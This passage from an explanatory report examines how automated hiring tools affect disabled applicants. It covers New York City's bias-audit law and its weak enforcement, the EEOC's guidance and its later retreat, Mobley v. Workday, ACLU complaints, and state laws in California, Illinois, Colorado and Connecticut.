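Some correlations harm disabled people even though they are easy to explain. Tippins said that employers typically need less rigorous evidence to justify predicting absence or staff turnover, because these matter in every job. Kim warned that a model favoring people unlikely to leave the workforce would screen out disabled workers who are fully able to do the job. In such cases, the main protection would come from other parts of the Standards, which limit tests to essential functions and require the least discriminatory valid method.

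Every audit would have to cover validity, which may matter even more for disabled applicants. The Uniform Guidelines, as published on the government's eCFR site, do not require a validity study if a test has no adverse impact. A tool that harms disabled people may never show an adverse impact in the figures, so under that rule nobody would have to check whether it works. Tippins likewise said that employers should validate a test whether or not it has an adverse impact.

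### New York City's Local Law 144

Before any law required audits, the vendor pymetrics paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to audit its hiring algorithm, and they found that it satisfied the four-fifths rule. Friedman, who generally favors such tools, warned against reading too much into this. The audit compared men with women and racial groups with one another, but did not examine combinations such as Black women or Asian men. It also did not show that the tool picked the best candidates, and the company's payment could have influenced the auditors. The result provides no evidence about disabled applicants.

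Pymetrics was a leading supporter of a New York City bill to require bias audits, but Givens, Schellmann and Stoyanovich wanted a stronger version. Their March 2021 op-ed, summarized in Keller's *Op-ed Proposes Measures to Mitigate Bias in the Use of A.I* (2021), called for the bill to cover all automated hiring tools used in the city. They also wanted audit results made public and vendors to tell candidates in advance how a tool would screen them.

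The city passed the bill later that year as Local Law 144, with some of the provisions the op-ed had called for. Employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. But the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, a narrower test than the one in the Standards. The fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. According to OnLabor, a labor law blog, CDT complained that the city had significantly diluted the bill by weakening the audit and notice requirements and taking rulemaking power away from its human rights commission.

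The required audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by disability. An employer could therefore pass the audit while using a game that blind applicants cannot play. Adding disability to the comparisons would help only a little, because pass rates poorly reflect how a tool affects disabled applicants. The law would need something like the Standards' separate check on accessibility.

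Few employers seem to have published audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that students examined 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. The others did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used a covered tool, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs is covered.

The New York State Comptroller then audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In the audit, published in December 2025, the Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one case of noncompliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department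 had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post audits, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to do better.

The city's experience supports the coalition's view that a weak audit law achieves little. It also suggests that the Standards could be hard to enforce, because they too would depend on an agency and would give it far more to do. An agency that misses unpublished audits would struggle to license auditors and approve every automated tool for every job.

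### A ban or a lighter rule

Some critics think cities should not rely on audits at all. While the New York bill was pending, Albert Fox Cahn and Justin Sherman of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a civil rights group, argued in Fast Company's *We don't need weak laws governing AI in hiring* that nobody knew whether bias audits worked. They said a weak law could be worse than none because it would give bad tools a seal of approval, and they compared checking only a tool's algorithm to declaring a car safe because its engine runs well.

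Cahn and Sherman proposed a moratorium, although the headline calls for a ban. Employers would return to manual methods until the city had rules that worked. This would protect applicants from faulty software, but it would also return them to human recruiters, whose record on disability is poor, and remove tools that help some disabled people. The Standards are closer to a moratorium than they first appear, because employers could not use any automated tool until the government had approved it.

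Employers object that even New York's rules are too burdensome. Friedman said that having to publish audits may discourage companies from using the tools, and that they may lose good candidates during a ten-day wait. He told the EEOC that none of the clients he had spoken to opposed audits themselves, even by outsiders, as long as the auditors were competent. He suggested giving employers some legal protection if they audit themselves in good faith, as Massachusetts does for equal pay. Kim was wary of this kind of approach because research on sexual harassment law had found that companies often adopted procedures that looked good but did not address the underlying problem.

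Friedman's objection applies even more strongly to the Standards, though he was not discussing them. The Standards define a position as a job at a particular employer, so a vendor could not sell one audit to all its customers. A company using a tool for 30 different jobs would need 30 audits before using it and 30 more every year. Even a paper arithmetic test given to 100 applicants a year would need an audit.

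Part of that cost is for work that employers should arguably be doing already. In CDIA's transcript, Tippins tells the EEOC that an employer cannot assume a test validated for one job will work for another. When a commissioner suspected that vendors of off-the-shelf products skip this step, Tippins replied that "some do, some don't". The case for relief from the yearly repetition is stronger, since a full new audit may find little if the test and the job haven't changed, especially if only a few people have taken the test.

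## Getting the law enforced: the EEOC, the courts and the states

Few applicants have sued over hiring tools. Most don't know what a test measures, and Givens told Spitfire Strategies in 2021 that those who suspect discrimination still have to take on a large employer. An applicant must also file a charge with the EEOC before going to court. The likely payout is modest, because federal law caps compensatory and punitive damages in an ADA hiring case at $50,000 to $300,000, depending on the employer's size.

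From 2020 on, Givens and CDT asked federal agencies for guidance on how the ADA applies to hiring software and for better records. They also wanted the EEOC to open investigations itself. The EEOC doesn't have to wait for a complaint, because any of its commissioners can file a charge against an employer. It can also subpoena documents that a rejected applicant would never see, so it could find out what a test measures before anyone sues.

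### Guidance and a hearing, 2022–2023

The EEOC and the Justice Department each published guidance on hiring software and the ADA on May 12, 2022. The Justice Department, which enforces the Act against state and local governments, wrote a short introduction. The EEOC's longer, more practical document told employers that they are generally responsible for a discriminatory tool even if a vendor built it, and that they should tell applicants how to request an accommodation. It also warned them that a vendor who calls a tool "bias-free" might be referring only to bias based on race and sex.

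One of the EEOC's examples was a chatbot that rejects anyone with a long gap in employment. If an applicant had stopped working to get medical treatment, the chatbot may have screened them out because of a disability.

The EEOC took up the subject again at a public hearing on January 31, 2023. Its *Navigating Employment Discrimination in AI and Automated Systems* (2023) lists twelve witnesses in three panels, including academics, lawyers for workers and for employers, and advocates. None represented a disability organization, although Scherer spoke for CDT about disability.

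Scherer called the 2022 guidance "a great first step" and asked the full Commission to go further. The guidance advised employers to measure only abilities that are truly necessary for the job, and he wanted the EEOC to make that advice a rule and enforce it. He also asked for guidance saying that a correlation alone does not make a test job-related. Because the Uniform Guidelines do not cover disability, he wanted the EEOC to explain how employers should analyze impact and validity under the ADA, through a formal rule if feasible.

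These requests were more realistic for disability than for race or sex. Congress gave the EEOC power to write binding regulations on employment under the ADA, but under Title VII the agency can issue only procedural rules and guidance.

ReNika Moore of the ACLU also wanted stronger enforcement. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce emphasized the benefits of AI and was wary of new regulation. Friedman, the employers' lawyer, was open to audits if they came with some legal protection.

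That May, the EEOC published Title VII guidance telling employers to treat hiring software like any other selection procedure. The agency said employers could use the four-fifths rule as a first check but not as proof that a tool was lawful, and that they could be liable for rejecting a less discriminatory algorithm they had considered. The guidance did not cover disability, which left open the gap Scherer had described.

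The EEOC also sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company whose software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company paid $365,000 to settle in 2023. But that software was a simple age filter, and the case did not involve disability.

### The federal retreat since 2025

In January 2025, days after President Trump took office, the EEOC removed both of its documents from its website. The Justice Department withdrew eleven pieces of ADA guidance that March, but its document on hiring software was not among them. The EEOC's removals deprived employers and applicants of the fullest federal explanation of how the law applies to software, but did not change the law.

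On April 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact law. That September, the EEOC reportedly decided to stop investigating charges that allege only disparate impact, according to the Office of Bobby Scott, a senior House Democrat. Trump had by then fired two of the agency's three Democratic commissioners. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it issued the guidance, objected to the new policy. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) argued that civil rights law rightly judges any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires.

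The Uniform Guidelines may be rescinded next. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage employers to consider race. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, cited that opinion when it removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The employers' law firm Ogletree reports that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November that would rescind them effective January 2027. The proposal had gone to the White House for review by October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but no final rule had appeared by early December.

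Disabled applicants would lose little directly, because the guidelines never covered them. They could lose more indirectly if employers stop checking whether their tests work. Ogletree advises employers not to stop, because the disparate impact rules remain in Title VII and private plaintiffs and states can still enforce them.

Federal policy on records has moved away from what CDT wanted. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the annual reports in which larger employers break down their workforce by race, sex and national origin. The commissioners approved the proposal two to one, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Those reports never covered disability, so a change for federal contractors matters more for disability discrimination. Littler's *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability* describes a final rule of August 21, 2026, that eliminates the form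 on which contractors invited applicants and employees to disclose a disability. Many people presumably left the form blank, but it was one of the few large sources of disability data on job applicants.

### ADA claims that do not need group statistics

The retreat on disparate impact affects some disabled applicants much more than others. Several ADA claims depend on what happened to one person, and the EEOC can still investigate most of them under its new policy.

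| What happened | ADA claim | Are group statistics needed? | Does the retreat affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blind applicant cannot play a game, and the employer refuses an alternative | Refusal to accommodate | No | No |
| A game scores an applicant's hand tremor as poor attention | Test format | No | Probably not |
| An employer gives a clinical personality test before making an offer | Medical examination | No | No |
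| A game rejects an applicant with ADHD for a trait the job doesn't require | Screening out an individual | No | Unclear |
| A questionnaire rejects people with depression at a high rate | Screening out a class | Usually | Yes |

The claim by the applicant with ADHD is uncertain because courts often treat the screening-out rule as the ADA's version of disparate impact. The EEOC could therefore close the charge, even though the applicant needs no statistics to prove it. The applicant could still sue after receiving a right-to-sue notice from the agency, but would lose a free investigation. That loss is serious because the applicant may not know what the game scored, whereas someone who asks for an accommodation at least knows whether the employer refused it.

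### Mobley v. Workday

The main court case on hiring tools is against a vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening platform. All of them rejected him, often within minutes, according to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026). In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. The ruling by the United States District Court, N.D. California, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) describes his disabilities as anxiety and depression.

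In that ruling, on July 12, 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated rejecting applicants to its software. She did not accept his alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC had filed a brief arguing that a vendor could be directly liable for discrimination caused by its AI. The agency's later change of policy does not undo the ruling, which interprets the statutes themselves. But Lin decided only that the claims could proceed, and the court has not found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

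Lin extended the case against Workday on June 22, 2026, by letting claims under California's civil rights law go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under that law Workday can be liable for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers are liable. The plaintiffs say Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. If so, applicants in other states may be able to use California law against it.

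The same order let another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, expand her disability claim. She alleges that hiring algorithms can treat medical leave, or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, as signs of poor health. HR Dive reports that the plaintiffs link such patterns to conditions including cancer and asthma. Her allegation resembles the EEOC's chatbot example, except that an algorithm might learn the pattern from data without anyone programming it to reject people with gaps in their work history. Lin decided only that Hughes could add these allegations, which remain unproven, as does Mobley's own ADA claim.

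The case also shows how hard it is to learn what a tool does, even after suing. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that on May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. She found that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. Ogletree advises employers to run their own analyses through lawyers for much the same reason. The Civil Rights Standards would instead require employers to publish detailed audit summaries.

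The next dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's filings of November 10, 2026. Workday opposed nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination, saying the classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. It also asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, arguing that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of them.

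Workday says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and unanswered applications both from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If that is accurate, a quick rejection is weaker evidence that the software is biased. The comparison does not show that the features are fair, because the declarations come from people who joined the lawsuit and do not compare pass rates for different groups.

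Disability may be the hardest of the four grounds for a class action. The ADA protects applicants as individuals, which helps someone suing alone, but a tool may treat people with anxiety, cancer and low vision in very different ways. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She has already ruled that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal that decision immediately.

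### The ACLU's complaints

The ACLU has gone to agencies instead. In May 2024, it asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Aon for marketing its hiring assessments as free of bias. It argued that Aon's personality test asks about traits closely associated with autism and with mental health conditions such as depression. The complaint alleges deceptive advertising, so it does not require proof that the test kept a particular person from getting a job. The ACLU also filed EEOC charges on behalf of an autistic applicant who had taken Aon's tests.

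In March 2025, the ACLU of Colorado and other lawyers filed complaints against Intuit and HireVue with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency. Their client, a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit, had sought a promotion that required a HireVue video interview. She said Intuit refused her request for human captioning, then turned her down and advised her to practice "active listening". HireVue replied that Intuit had not used HireVue's AI-based assessment in the interview. That could defeat a claim of biased scoring, but it does not address the complaint about captioning.

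Outsiders may not learn what happens to these complaints. The EEOC cannot make charges public, and the FTC has no duty to act on a complaint from an advocacy group.

### State laws and attempts to override them

States have meanwhile been adding their own rules. Of the three compared here, California's are the most useful to disabled applicants. Under employment regulations in effect since October 2025, a tool that measures reaction time or dexterity may discriminate against disabled people, and an employer may have to offer an accommodation. A puzzle or game that reveals a disability can count as a medical inquiry. The regulations treat a vendor that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent and require employers to keep data from automated systems for four years. They do not require audits, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias and what it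 did about the results.

Illinois has a shorter law, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, including disabled people, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Employers must also tell applicants when they use AI in hiring. The law requires no audit and gives less detail than California's regulations on how a test might harm a disabled person.

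Colorado passed the most detailed law of the three in 2024, but its legislators have repeatedly reconsidered it. As passed, it would require vendors and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Employers would have to assess their tools every year, explain rejections and, where feasible, let applicants appeal to a person. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it. In 2025, the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 after businesses objected to the cost.

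Connecticut has addressed the narrower problem of employers blaming software for a rejection. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October 1, 2026, employers there cannot use AI as a defense against a discrimination claim.

Trump and his allies in Congress have tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, Trump criticized Colorado's law and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the challenges depend on the courts. California's and Illinois's rules may be harder to challenge because they are part of general civil rights codes that also apply to human recruiters.

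### Givens after the 2026 elections

Givens spoke about public demand for regulation in a podcast discussion after the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats made large gains. She said people feel that neither the economy nor the government is working for them (Hendrix, 2026, *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*). She criticized lawmakers for failing to provide "meaningful guardrails" while people keep hearing that technology will transform the country. Her opening remarks were about affordability and distrust of institutions and technology companies, and did not mention hiring or disability.
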